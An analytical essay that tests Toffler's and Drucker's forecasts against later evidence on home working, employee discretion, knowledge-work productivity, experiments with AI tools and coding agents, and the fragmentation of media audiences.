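If Toffler's 20 to 30 years is a deadline, it passed in 2010, and full days at home were still below 10% in 2019. His assumption that 15% would work at home "part- or full-time" within 25 years was met early only on the loosest definition. The time-use survey found that 19% of workers did some of their work at home in 2003, but that includes people who took papers home, which is not what he was describing. His forecast holds up best against his later date of about 2025 for the end of the whole transition. By then a significant slice of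 the workforce was at home for part of the week, though most of those people had worked that way for only five years.

### Who went home

Toffler thought clerical work could perhaps move into the home most easily, because typing, entering data and preparing invoices require few meetings. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 25% of office support workers teleworked at least some of the time, compared with 65% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations, 56% of business and financial specialists, and 53% of lawyers and other legal workers.

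This comparison is slightly unfair to him. Office support includes receptionists and postal workers, who have to be in a particular place, and employers have since eliminated many of the typing jobs he had in mind. Among teleworkers, 56% of clerks spent all their hours at home, compared with 43% of professionals. Barrero and colleagues likewise found that fully remote employees tend to work in payroll, telephone support and routine administration, where an employer can easily check the results.

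Toffler was more accurate about highly skilled work. He expected researchers, economists and people who design organisations to need both close contact with colleagues and time alone, and he thought many people would work partly at home and partly elsewhere. Hybrid work now follows that pattern. A typical hybrid employee goes to the workplace from Tuesday to Thursday for meetings and training, and works at home on Monday and Friday on tasks that need concentration. In the year to August 2026, 26% of full-time American employees had a hybrid arrangement, more than twice as many as worked only at home.

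Toffler's estimates for factories came from managers' judgments of what was possible. At Hewlett-Packard's plant in Colorado Springs, the manufacturing manager thought that 250 of the 1,000 people in production could technically work at home. In 2025, only 5% of American production workers teleworked at all. Across all of manufacturing, including engineers and office staff, 20% did.

Toffler also thought home workers who bought their own equipment might become independent entrepreneurs. Self-employed people are much more likely than employees to work at home, but about five in six American teleworkers in 2025 were employed by someone else.

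### Three experiments

Surveys cannot show whether working from home makes people more productive, because employers may choose their best or worst staff to work from home. To avoid this problem, researchers have randomly assigned people to work at home or in the office.

Nicholas Bloom, James Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on working from home at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency that Liang co-founded and chaired, and published the results in *Does Working from Home Work?* (2015). Of 996 staff in two departments of the Shanghai call centre, 503 volunteered, and 249 of those qualified because they had at least six months' service, broadband and a room of their own to work in. For nine months, the qualified volunteers with even-numbered birthdays worked four shifts a week at home and the fifth in the office, while the rest stayed in the office.

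The performance of Ctrip's home workers rose by 13%. About nine points of that came from working more minutes per shift, as they took fewer breaks and sick days, and the other four came from handling more calls per minute. They were half as likely to quit as office staff. But they won fewer promotions than office staff who performed equally well, and many were lonely. When Ctrip then let everyone choose where to work, more than half of the people in the trial switched, and the gain from working at home rose to 22%.

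The second trial, by Bloom, Ruobing Han and Liang, involved very different jobs. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024) followed 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing, finance and similar work at the same company, by then called Trip.com. Half of them could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays for six months. Their performance reviews and chances of promotion over the next two years were no better or worse than their colleagues'. Resignations fell by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%.

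In *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (2023), David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Sumit Shinde report nearly the opposite of the call-centre result. They hired data-entry workers in Chennai, India, and randomly assigned them to work at home or in an office. Those at home were 18% less productive. Two-thirds of the gap was present on the first day, and the rest emerged because the office workers learned faster.

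Toffler's distinction between routine and creative work cannot explain this disagreement, because answering calls and entering data are both routine tasks that people do alone and employers can easily measure. The differences between the workers probably matter more. Ctrip's home workers were experienced volunteers with a quiet room, and they still spent a day a week with their managers. The Indian workers were new to the job and had to learn it at home. The type of task does help explain the hybrid result. A marketing team needs its members to meet, and three shared days in the office seem to have been enough.

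The two studies of routine work also differ on the effect of choice. At Ctrip, letting people choose where to work raised the gain. In Chennai, the people who preferred to work at home were 12% faster and more accurate to begin with, but their productivity fell by 27% when they worked there, compared with 13% for those who preferred the office. Many had children or other relatives to look after, or came from poorer households, so their preference reflected these constraints as well as where they worked best. Another difference is that Ctrip's staff chose after nine months' experience. Toffler listed "kids running around" among the objections to his idea, and the Chennai results seem to support that objection.

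### Why it took a pandemic

Toffler expected work to move into the home when telecommunication became cheaper than commuting. Based on figures he took from Nilles, commuting cost each insurance employee in Los Angeles about $1,330 a year at 1974 prices. By 2005 a broadband line cost roughly $500 a year, and a $1,000 computer that lasted three years added about $330. Telecommunication therefore cost about $830 a year, less than commuting even before adjusting for thirty years of inflation. It was cheaper even though petrol prices, which Toffler expected to keep rising, were low for most of the 1980s and 1990s. Yet 93% of full workdays were still worked away from home in 2019.

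Some of the delay was technical. Zoom, Slack and Dropbox did not exist in 2000, and almost nobody had broadband at home. By 2018 more than 70% of American adults did. The managers who told Toffler that a third of their staff could work at home with 1979 technology were thinking of terminals and telephone lines, which suited some jobs much better than others. Toffler described a British company that already had about 400 programmers, nearly all of them working from home. For most office work, adequate tools had probably been available for only about a decade when the pandemic began.

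Barrero and colleagues attribute the lasting change to what people learned in 2020. In their surveys, most American workers had been more productive at home than they expected, and employers planned more days at home for the workers whose productivity had most exceeded their expectations. Ctrip had already published large gains from its own trial, with little effect on other companies, but that trial could show only what happens when one company's staff work from home. In 2020 customers, suppliers and rivals all went home at once, so a salesperson could discover that clients would accept a video call. The pandemic also reduced the stigma of working from home and made companies buy equipment they had been putting off.

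Comparisons between places with similar technology support this explanation. Countries and regions with longer and stricter lockdowns had more home working afterwards. In a survey of full-time employees in spring 2023, Americans worked at home 1.4 days a week, while the average for six Asian economies, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, was 0.7. Those three had excellent networks but smaller homes and fewer deaths from Covid-19. Managers in the same industry also made different decisions about home working, although cheap communication made it possible for all of them. In 2022 the share of engineering vacancies that allowed some remote work was zero at Tesla, 8% at Ford, 23% at General Motors and 45% at Honda.

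Commuting still matters, as Toffler thought, but it does more to explain who works at home than when the shift happened. In the most crowded parts of the United States, where commutes are long, people worked at home on more than 40% of paid days between 2021 and mid-2023, compared with about 25% in sparsely populated areas. Differences in jobs and residents account for half of that gap. Toffler also expected employees to accept lower pay in return for less travel. Americans value the option of working at home two or three days a week at about 8% of their pay. Barrero and colleagues surveyed more than 600 executives in 2022, and the responses implied that remote work would reduce wage growth by a total of two percentage points over two years.

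In Toffler's defense, he named the social obstacles himself. His list includes distrust of unsupervised staff, the need for face-to-face contact, cramped houses, zoning rules, hostile unions and people who do not want to spend all day with their spouse. He warned that problems of management and motivation would make the shift "both prolonged and, perhaps, painful". He even wrote that a small "kick" to a social system can cause large changes.

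This defence excuses the delay better than it supports his theory, because the remark about kicks would fit almost any sudden change, in any direction. He called some of the objections "pseudoreasons" and mainly answered them by saying that people three hundred years ago had equally good reasons to think nobody would leave the fields for factories. He expected rising fuel prices, property costs and environmental campaigns to overcome the resistance, but an outside shock overcame it instead. He was right that people would come to work at home and that cheap communication would be necessary, but wrong to think that the cost of communication would determine when they moved.

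### Cities, energy and family life

At least a tenth of American workers now work only at home, so Toffler's predictions about the effects can be checked. He imagined that the biggest office towers might stand half empty "within our lifetimes". Both Tofflers died before the pandemic, but the prediction was close. About a fifth of American office space was vacant in 2025, and entry-card records from the security company Kastle Systems showed attendance at little more than half its pre-pandemic level.

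In July 2022, visits to the business districts of America's largest cities were at 60% of their pre-pandemic level, while small cities had almost recovered. Between February 2020 and November 2022, house prices rose by 9% in city centres, 32% in suburbs and 40% in the outer commuter belt. This is the kind of dispersal Toffler predicted, but over a short distance. A hybrid employee who commutes three days a week can live further out, but not in another part of the country.

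The energy forecast was weaker. Toffler wrote that replacing 12 to 14% of urban commuting in 1975 would have saved 75 million barrels of petrol and ended American petrol imports. That was true only of petrol refined abroad. Most imports were crude oil, and the saving would have equalled about 3% of all the oil the country imported that year, too little to change its position in the Middle East. Comparing the energy used by a car and a computer terminal also leaves out the energy people use at home and on other trips. Yanqiu Tao and colleagues allowed for both in a 2023 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They estimated that working only at home can cut the carbon emissions associated with a job by more than half, but that working there one day a week cuts them by 2%, partly because the office still needs heating.

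Toffler imagined couples sharing a job at the same console and their children learning the trade. Most people gained time instead. In *Time Savings When Working from Home* (2023), Cevat Giray Aksoy and colleagues found that people in 27 countries saved an average of 72 minutes for each day they worked at home. These workers spent about 40% of the saved time on their jobs and 11% on looking after others.

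The rate of working from home is seven percentage points higher for Americans with a child under eight, according to Buckman and colleagues. The pattern also holds for men, whereas the experts Toffler cited from the Institute for the Future had pictured married secretaries staying at home with small children. In data from 2021 and 2022, living with a child under 14 was associated with 5.5 points more home working for men and only about 3 for women. The difference between men and women is also much smaller than the difference between people with and without degrees.

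Two of the changes Toffler hoped for came about without the electronic cottage. He thought people would put down roots if they could change jobs without moving house. About 20% of Americans moved in a typical year in the mid-1980s, and fewer than 10% did in 2019, before most of them had ever worked a full day at home. He also suspected that couples who work together divorce less. Divorce has become less common since the early 1980s, and most of that decline also came before 2020.

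People moved house less often, but community life did not revive as Toffler expected. He had predicted fuller churches and clubs, and neighbours going out together after a day at home. According to Gallup, 70% of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 1999 and 47% did in 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 30% of people socialised on an average day in 2025, down from 38% in 2015. These averages include people who never work at home, so they cannot show that home working makes anyone less sociable. But if home workers do go out more in their neighbourhoods, there are too few of them to reverse the overall decline.

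## Surveys and experiments on how knowledge workers work

In *Management* (1973), which Nickols excerpts, Drucker wrote that "only self-motivation and self-direction" could make knowledge workers productive, and that nobody could supervise the most advanced of them. Both claims apply in the office as much as at home. In *The Age of Discontinuity*, he had called making knowledge work productive "the great management task of this century".

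The claim about self-direction is about what works, which is not always what employers do. Still, if supervision wastes knowledge workers' abilities, companies that gave them freedom should have outperformed the rest, and freedom should have spread as knowledge jobs multiplied. But researchers in Britain, who have asked employees the same questions since 1992, have found that employees' freedom has shrunk.

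### Thirty years of lost discretion

The evidence comes from the Skills and Employment Survey, a series of eight national surveys that began in 1986. Interviewers ask people how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. Researchers call this task discretion. Gallie, Felstead and Green (2002), in *Changing Patterns of Employee Involvement*, scored each answer from 0, for no influence, to 3, for a great deal, and averaged the four. The average for all employees fell from 2.43 in 1992 to 2.18 in 2001. Felstead, Gallie and colleagues (2007), in *Skills at Work, 1986 to 2006*, added another wave and compared occupations:

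| Occupation | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 2.71 | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.51 |
| Professionals | 2.54 | 2.48 | 2.23 | 2.27 |
| Associate professionals, such as technicians | 2.60 | 2.38 | 2.30 | 2.25 |
| Administrative and secretarial | 2.45 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| Skilled trades | 2.37 | 2.29 | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| Elementary, such as cleaners and labourers | 2.24 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.81 |

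Almost all of the decline among professionals came between 1997 and 2001. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because professionals' scores were similar in the 1992 and 1997 surveys, and the 2001 and 2006 scores were similar to each other, even though each survey questioned different people.

The comparison with skilled trades fits poorly with Drucker's view that an employer could tell manual workers, but not knowledge workers, how to do their jobs. In 1992 professionals had much more control over how they worked than electricians, mechanics and other skilled tradespeople, but by 2006 the two groups had almost the same amount.

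Drucker was right that, at any one time, people whose jobs require more knowledge have more freedom at work. In 2001 the average score for freedom was 2.36 in jobs that required the highest qualifications and 1.98 in jobs that required none. The share of jobs needing a higher-education qualification rose from 20% in 1986 to 30% in 2006, which should have raised the national average. The average fell instead, because people in nearly every kind of job reported less freedom than their predecessors had.

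The decline stopped between 2001 and 2012 and then resumed. Reports on the later waves give the share of employees with high discretion, meaning those whose average answer rounds to "a great deal". Gallie, writing for IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, gives a share of 62% for 1992. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report 44% for 2012 and 34% for 2024, the latest wave, in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*

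Higher-skilled employees escaped the trend between 2012 and 2017, when the gap between them and everyone else widened. But from 2017 to 2024, managers, professionals and associate professionals lost about as many percentage points as the least skilled. On a stricter measure, 17% of people in these higher-skilled occupations had a great deal of influence over all four aspects of their work in the 2024 survey, compared with 15% of British workers in general.

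Teachers are a good test because they have long training and mostly work out of their superiors' sight. *Teachers having to work harder than any other professionals, says study* (2021) reports Francis Green's analysis of answers from 857 teachers. The share with a great deal of influence over how they did their tasks fell from 48% in 2012 to 31% in 2017. The share who worked at very high speed rose from 16% in 1992 to 58% in 2017.

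All these figures depend on people's own judgement. Someone who has come to expect more freedom may describe the same job as less free. The 2024 survey also interviewed only 32% of the people selected for it, compared with 50% in 2017. Neither problem easily explains why professionals' scores dropped so far in four years.

A more serious limitation is that the survey covers only Britain, while Drucker was writing mainly about American companies. British governments introduced school inspections, league tables and performance targets from the 1990s onwards, which may have reduced the freedom of teachers and other public employees. These policies cannot be the only cause, though, because discretion fell slightly more in finance than in education between 1992 and 2006.

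### Where the control came from

Closer supervision accounts for little of the change. Felstead and colleagues report that 35% of employees were very or quite closely supervised in 1986 and 38% in 2006. Other pressures grew much more. The share of employees who mentioned fellow workers among the things that determined how hard they worked rose from 29% in 1986 to 50% in 2001. Over the same period, mentions of clients or customers rose from 37% to 57%, and mentions of reports and appraisals rose from 15% to 30%.

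Drucker might have welcomed some of this, because he wanted colleagues and feedback on results to take over coordination from bosses. The survey gives his view some support, since people who mentioned clients or appraisals had more discretion than people who mentioned a supervisor, and much more than those who mentioned a machine.

But an employer can also use feedback as a threat. Drucker wrote in 1973 that "the stick is no longer available to the manager". Nickols, a consultant who otherwise admires him, replies that a bad appraisal can damage or destroy a career.

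The effect of computers on employees' discretion depended on how they used them. In 1997 employees who used computers for simple procedures, such as printing invoices, clearly had more discretion than those who didn't use them at all. By 2001 that advantage had almost disappeared, and Gallie and colleagues suspected that employers were using the computers to monitor staff. People who used computers for analysis or design lost much less.

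Monitoring by machine still looked fairly uncommon in 2024, as far as workers knew. About 14% of workers who used automated equipment said it monitored their work, and 6% said it specified what they had to do and when.

Teamwork spread too, as Drucker expected, but most teams had little independence. According to IPA, 62% of British employees worked in teams in 2024, up from 43% in 2001. The share in teams with a significant say over their own tasks fell from 22% to 15% between 2017 and 2024. An employee can therefore work in what looks like one of Drucker's task forces while someone else decides how the work is done.

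### Routine work inside knowledge jobs

Surveys record how much influence people think they have, but not what they do all day. Darr and Warhurst (2008), in *Assumptions, assertions and the need for evidence*, complained that sociologists and management writers seldom studied the work itself. They said both groups assumed that work had changed and went straight to discussing knowledge workers' place in the class system or the difficulty of managing them.

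Researchers who studied knowledge workers often found that their work was routine. In *All they lack is a chain*, Bob Carter and colleagues (2011) studied British tax offices that had adopted lean production, a method from Toyota's car factories. Staff who had once dealt with a taxpayer's whole case now handled one stage of it, and managers checked their output against hourly targets. The system resembled Taylor's scientific management. Drucker thought Taylor's approach could not work where the task first had to be defined, but the tax authority had managers define it.

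*What is a Skilled Job?* examined two British call centres, a newer kind of office. Some academics had begun to call such jobs skilled because staff have to manage their own and their customers' emotions. The study found that this label exaggerated how much variety and control the workers had. It also argued that the ability to endure a badly designed job should not be treated as a skill.

Thompson, Warhurst and Callaghan (2001), in *Ignorant Theory and Knowledgeable Workers*, expected employment to grow mainly in low-level service jobs. That forecast also has problems, because managers and professionals have steadily increased their share of American employment.

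Drucker's defenders can reply that critics stretch the category of knowledge work. A call-centre agent reading from a script is not a specialist who knows more than the boss, and Drucker explicitly exempted "the very lowest levels of knowledge work" from his rule about self-direction. This is a good answer to the call-centre study but a weaker one to the surveys, in which teachers and other professionals also lost discretion.

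The reply also creates a problem, because Drucker could say that knowledge workers took more than half of most companies' payrolls only by counting routine office staff among them.

### Freedom and efficiency

Employers may have ignored Drucker's advice, so falling discretion does not show that the advice was bad. The 2017 wave of the survey offers some evidence that he was right. Felstead, Gallie and colleagues, in *Productivity in Britain*, asked employees whether they had suggested ways to make work more efficient. Among those with a great deal of influence over how they did their jobs, 21% said their suggestions had made a great deal of difference, compared with 8% of other employees. The link remained when the researchers controlled for occupation, education and industry.

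Causation could run the other way, since managers may give more freedom to people who already have good ideas. Employees also rated their own suggestions. A randomized trial of discretion, like Ctrip's trials of working from home, would be much more convincing.

In their report on the 2024 wave, Gallie and colleagues criticise British employers for reducing participation while productivity growth was poor. The timing does not suggest that one caused the other. Discretion fell fastest in the 1990s, when British output per hour was still growing at a normal rate. Productivity growth collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, in the middle of the one long period when discretion held steady.

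### What companies got for their money

In 1967 Drucker complained that business was paying for knowledge workers but "isn't getting much back". American output per hour was growing at almost 3% a year, but his point was that this growth had not accelerated even though companies were spending much more on educated staff. His complaint had a stronger basis from 1973 to 1995, when productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year while the numbers of knowledge workers and computers multiplied. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

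Growth then returned to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2005, partly because computers were finally delivering gains. The makers of computers and chips improved their products very quickly, and retailers and wholesalers used information technology to track stock and reorganise deliveries. But a supermarket chain that manages its goods better, moving them through its warehouses faster, may have done little to free its specialists.

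After the revival, productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year until 2019, then averaged roughly 2% from then to 2025. Output per hour doubles in 24 years at 3% annual growth, but takes 47 years at 1.5%. For most of the period since Drucker set managers their great task, American productivity has grown more slowly than it did when he set it.

In his 1999 essay, Drucker moved the task of making knowledge workers productive from the twentieth century, where he had placed it in 1969, to the twenty-first. He said that work on their productivity had got about as far by 2000 as work on manual productivity had by 1900. This candid assessment meant that thirty years of management, including his own advice, had hardly begun to solve the problem.

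National figures cannot show how much of the disappointment is real, because much knowledge work has no countable output. A programmer who uses twice as many lines of code to build the same feature has not produced twice as much. A lawyer who finds a dangerous clause in ten minutes may do more for a client than one who bills for a week. Where nobody sells the product, as in most state schools, statisticians have often had to measure output by its cost, a method that by definition cannot detect higher productivity.

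In 1999 Drucker proposed judging the quality of knowledge work before its quantity. He would ask how many of a teacher's pupils learn anything before asking how many fit in the classroom, and whether a medical laboratory's results are reliable before asking how many tests it runs. He also wanted companies to make knowledge workers responsible for their own productivity, build learning, teaching and innovation into their jobs, and treat these workers as assets worth keeping rather than as costs.

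These principles are sensible, but only the first covers how to tell whether the others have worked. Companies meanwhile tried more tangible remedies, including databases of what their staff knew, open-plan offices and online directories of experts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Don't We Know More About Knowledge?*, some of this helped, but "much of it has been a waste of resources".

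### Experiments with AI tools

Experimenters can avoid part of the measurement problem by giving people similar tasks with and without a tool. Since 2020 they have done this with generative AI that writes text and code.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during online chats, which agents could ignore. Some agents received it months before others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Beginners gained most, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best agents became only slightly faster, and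 the quality of their work fell slightly.

The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies tended to work, so it passed the methods of good agents on to weaker ones. Taylor tried to do the same with a stopwatch, but with the assistant nobody had to write the method down.

The results also fit Garicano's model of hierarchy, which predicts that easier access to knowledge lets workers solve more problems themselves. Customers asked for a manager less often, and the gains were greatest on moderately rare problems, which an agent had seldom met but for which the system had enough examples.

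In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied work much closer to what Drucker had in mind. They recruited 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble and had them develop ideas for real products in a one-day workshop. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist. The experimenters randomly gave an AI system to half the individuals and half the pairs.

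Among people working without AI, judges scored proposals from pairs about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than proposals from individuals. Individuals with AI scored slightly more than a third of a standard deviation higher than individuals without it, so one person with AI did at least as well as two without.

Drucker thought that specialists needed organisations because each of them knew only part of what a product required. In the workshop, researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced a more even mixture. The AI seems to have supplied some of what an absent colleague would have known. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce the very best proposals, which is a reason to keep colleagues working together. However, the workshop lasted only a day and ended before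 the difficult parts of product development, so nobody had to manufacture or sell the results.

Trials with software developers gave less encouraging results at first. METR (2026), an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two. For the first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

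Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed, wrongly, that it had saved them 20%. Drucker wanted knowledge workers to take charge of their own productivity, but these programmers, who were capable and had complete freedom over how they worked, could not tell whether they had become faster or slower. The trial shows why self-direction requires continuous feedback on performance, as Drucker said, but few workplaces provide such feedback.

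A second trial began in August 2025, with better tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to shorten tasks, by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both results are also consistent with AI having no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then many developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

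A few missing tasks of that kind can hide the whole effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 10 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without it and 2 with it. AI then cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, since the researchers offered $50 an hour instead of $150. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did something else while the AI worked on it.

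### From tasks to company results

Executives in 2026 reported much smaller effects than the best of these trials suggest. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

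Arithmetic explains part of the gap. A customer support agent who resolves 15% more problems per hour needs 13% less time to resolve the same number. If support makes up a tenth of a company's payroll, the company saves 1.3% of payroll, before the cost of the software. Employees may also spend the time they save on something nobody measures, or work at a more comfortable pace.

The effect on profit can be even smaller. When a company cuts costs with a tool its competitors can also buy, prices tend to fall and customers get most of the benefit. Drucker looked for a return on knowledge workers in profit margins as well as productivity, but margins are a poor measure of the value of something every rival has.

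The survey covered years when most companies were using AI to draft text and answer questions, so it provides little evidence about systems that carry out whole jobs.

### The computer as moron

In the same 1967 essay, Drucker wrote that the computer "makes no decisions; it only carries out orders". He called it a total moron and regarded this as its strength. A manager who wants a computer to control stock must first work out how much stock is too much, so using the machine forces the manager to think. Drucker wrote, "The stupider the tool, the brighter the master has to be." Managers could then hand over everything they could define, and spend ten minutes a day on control instead of five hours. That would leave them time to go and look at what they could not define, mainly people and the world outside the company.

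His limit on what computers could do followed from the claim that "we cannot quantify what we cannot define". For decades this was a good guide. Software that approved loans or priced airline seats made decisions in a sense, but it applied formulas that people had chosen. Machine learning removed the limit, because programmers can train a system, such as the customer-support assistant, on examples of good work without being able to say what makes them good.

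AI agents have also made the first part of Drucker's claim untrue. An agent is a system that is given a goal, chooses the steps and uses other software to carry them out. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can take a description of a fault, read the program, look for the cause, change the code, run tests, and try something else if they fail. According to METR, Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in early 2026. By late 2026 agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

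Drucker distinguished knowledge work from the assembly line by saying that the task does not program the worker. By that test, AI agents now do knowledge work. An agent still works from a person's order, but an order to repair a fault does not specify the decisions needed to repair it, whether the order goes to an agent or an engineer.

This undermines his conclusion about managers. They had to think before using the old machine because it could do nothing with a vague instruction. An agent will accept a vague instruction, fill the gaps with guesses and return something plausible, so a manager can now get an answer without having worked out the question, though clear thinking still improves the result.

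Drucker's account of the manager has held up better than his account of the computer. In 1969 he said that specialists needed someone to plan, integrate and measure their work, and a programmer who runs several AI agents at once now does much the same. Measuring is the hardest part of that job because, as Drucker said, nobody can tell from a piece of knowledge work alone whether it has achieved anything. Programmers can run automated tests, which catch many of an agent's mistakes. A manager who asks an agent for a market forecast has no such test and may have to wait a year to learn whether it was accurate.

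## Observation of media and markets

Toffler expected cheap information to break up audiences and markets as well as offices. The evidence comes from audience ratings, company accounts and individual cases, and the ratings are the best evidence.

### What Toffler saw in 1980

Toffler thought the mass media had already begun to lose their audience. Sales of American daily newspapers fell from 63 million copies in 1973 to 62 million in 1978. The 25 biggest magazines lost 4 million in circulation between 1970 and 1977, while the population grew by 14 million. In 1977 television viewing fell for the first time. He attributed these declines to small competitors, such as cable, video games, cassette players, neighbourhood weeklies and magazines for skateboarders.

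Toffler set no threshold for his forecast's success, but he said the new media cut "deeply into the power of the networks". A fair test therefore has to measure whether control over what people see has spread out, as well as whether audiences have.

The numbers in Toffler's chapter came from other people and were mostly accurate. Industry experts expected 20 to 26 million cable subscribers by the end of 1981, and the total fell within that range. Marketers expected a million video recorders by 1981, and Americans soon owned far more.

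For interactive media, Toffler relied on visits. In Columbus, Ohio, subscribers to the Qube cable system could press buttons to question a politician or bid in a charity auction. In Ikoma, near Osaka, about 160 homes had a camera on top of the television, and a viewer joined his interview from her living room. Such cases can prove that a technology is possible and show how it works, but not that it will become typical, which depends on what it costs and how many people will pay. Warner, which ran Qube, gave up most of its interactive programmes in 1984 because they lost money.

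Toffler forecast more accurately when he drew on The Source, an early online service. He described a dozen photographers in a dozen cities using their computers to discuss lighting and film, and looking up the conversation months later. He was describing an internet forum about fifteen years before most people could use one.

### Audiences since 1980

Toffler repeated a former NBC president's forecast to the networks that their share of the prime-time audience would drop to 50% by the late 1980s. ABC, CBS and NBC had about nine-tenths of that audience in the late 1970s, around two-thirds at the end of the 1980s, and less than half by the late 1990s. The forecast was right about the direction and size of the drop, but put it roughly a decade too early.

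Audiences for individual programmes also shrank. In the 1979–80 season the most popular programme, *60 Minutes*, reached about 21 million homes in an average week. *Tracker*, the leading network drama of 2023–24, averaged about 11 million people, although the country's population was much larger by then. Live sport still draws mass audiences, with more than 120 million people watching the Super Bowl.

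Cable then lost viewers too. Fortune (2024) reported that broadcast channels had 22% of American television viewing in the spring of 2024 and cable had 29%. A year later, according to Fortune (2025), their shares were 18.5% and 23.4%, and streaming had overtaken the two combined. In August 2026, their shares were 17.5% and 18.9%. August is a poor month for broadcasters, and Nielsen (2026), which measures these audiences, had put broadcasters' share at 19.5% in July, during the World Cup. But the decline is much larger than the seasonal swings.

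Newspapers fit the theory less well. Their daily circulation recovered to about 63 million in the mid-1980s, then fell to little more than 20 million by 2022. The small local papers that Toffler expected to benefit also did badly. Researchers at Northwestern University found that more than a third of American newspapers have closed since 2005, most of them weeklies. Meanwhile, *The New York Times* has more than 12 million subscribers, over ten times its weekday circulation in 1980. Distance protected local papers from better-funded ones elsewhere until the web arrived.

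### Many makers, one distributor

Toffler took the number of radio stations as a sign of variety, but it is a poor measure of how many people decide what the stations broadcast. In 1996 Congress lifted the national limit on how many stations a company could own, and within about six years Clear Channel grew from roughly 40 stations to more than 1,200.

Online video separates the two more sharply. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*, reports that out of every 1,000 hours Americans spent watching television in August 2026, 175 went to broadcast channels and 158 to YouTube. Suppose that five equal broadcasters once had all 333 of those hours, and that 1,000 equally popular channels now share YouTube's 158. The five and the 1,000 are made-up round numbers. One measure of concentration is the probability that two hours picked at random come from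 the same source.

| Chance that two random hours have | All 333 hours with five broadcasters | 158 hours moved to YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| The same maker | 20% | 6% |
| The same distributor | 20% | 28% |

After the move, YouTube distributes 47% of viewing hours and each of the five broadcasters 10.5%. Two hours chosen at random are both on YouTube about 22% of the time (0.47 squared) and both with the same broadcaster 5.5% of the time (five times 0.105 squared), so they share a distributor about 28% of the time. But two hours on YouTube come from the same channel only once in a thousand times. The shift in viewing therefore concentrates distribution even as production becomes more fragmented.

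But if the comparison had started with three equal broadcasters instead of five, the chance of a shared distributor would have dipped slightly, from 33% to 32%. American television as a whole is still much less concentrated than it was in 1980, when each network had about 30% of prime time. In April 2026, the next two companies after YouTube were Disney, with 10.3%, and NBCUniversal and its former cable channels, with 8.2%, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen* (2026). So for television sets, Toffler was mostly right about power as well as audiences.

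YouTube influences what people watch through its recommendations, because nobody can browse billions of videos. In 2018 one of its executives said that these recommendations led to more than 70% of viewing time. This is different from a television network's power to decide what everyone watches at eight o'clock. Toffler nearly foresaw the reason for this influence when he argued that the more varied a society becomes, the more information has to flow between its parts to hold it together. He did not consider that a few companies might come to manage that flow.

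Advertising is now far more concentrated than viewing. In 1980 the three networks took about a tenth of American advertising money, although they had nearly all the prime-time audience. In 2024 Google's parent company, Meta and Amazon earned about $480 billion from advertising, close to half of what advertisers spent worldwide. The first figure is for the United States and the second is for the world, but the gap is too large for that to explain. A network had to show everyone the same commercial, which was no use to a plumber in one suburb. Demassified advertising made the platform companies bigger because they can show each person a different advertisement, and so also collect the money that used to go to local papers and classified pages.

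### The forecast restated in 1994

Toffler helped to restate the forecast in a 1994 manifesto, when the internet consisted of 2.2 million computers and was growing by 10 to 15% a month. *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) lists him as one of four "co-authors", but states that the text has the final "imprimatur" of no one. It is good evidence of how his circle applied the theory, and slightly weaker evidence of his own views.

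The manifesto is bolder than *The Third Wave*. Besides the death of bureaucracy, it forecasts a government "vastly smaller (perhaps by 50 percent or more)", but American federal spending was about 21% of national output in 1994 and is about 23% now. Dyson and colleagues also suggest that copyright may become unnecessary, because the most valuable knowledge will be made for one customer at one moment and nobody else will want to copy it. That describes a consultant's advice fairly well, but not films or computer programs, which are made for many customers.

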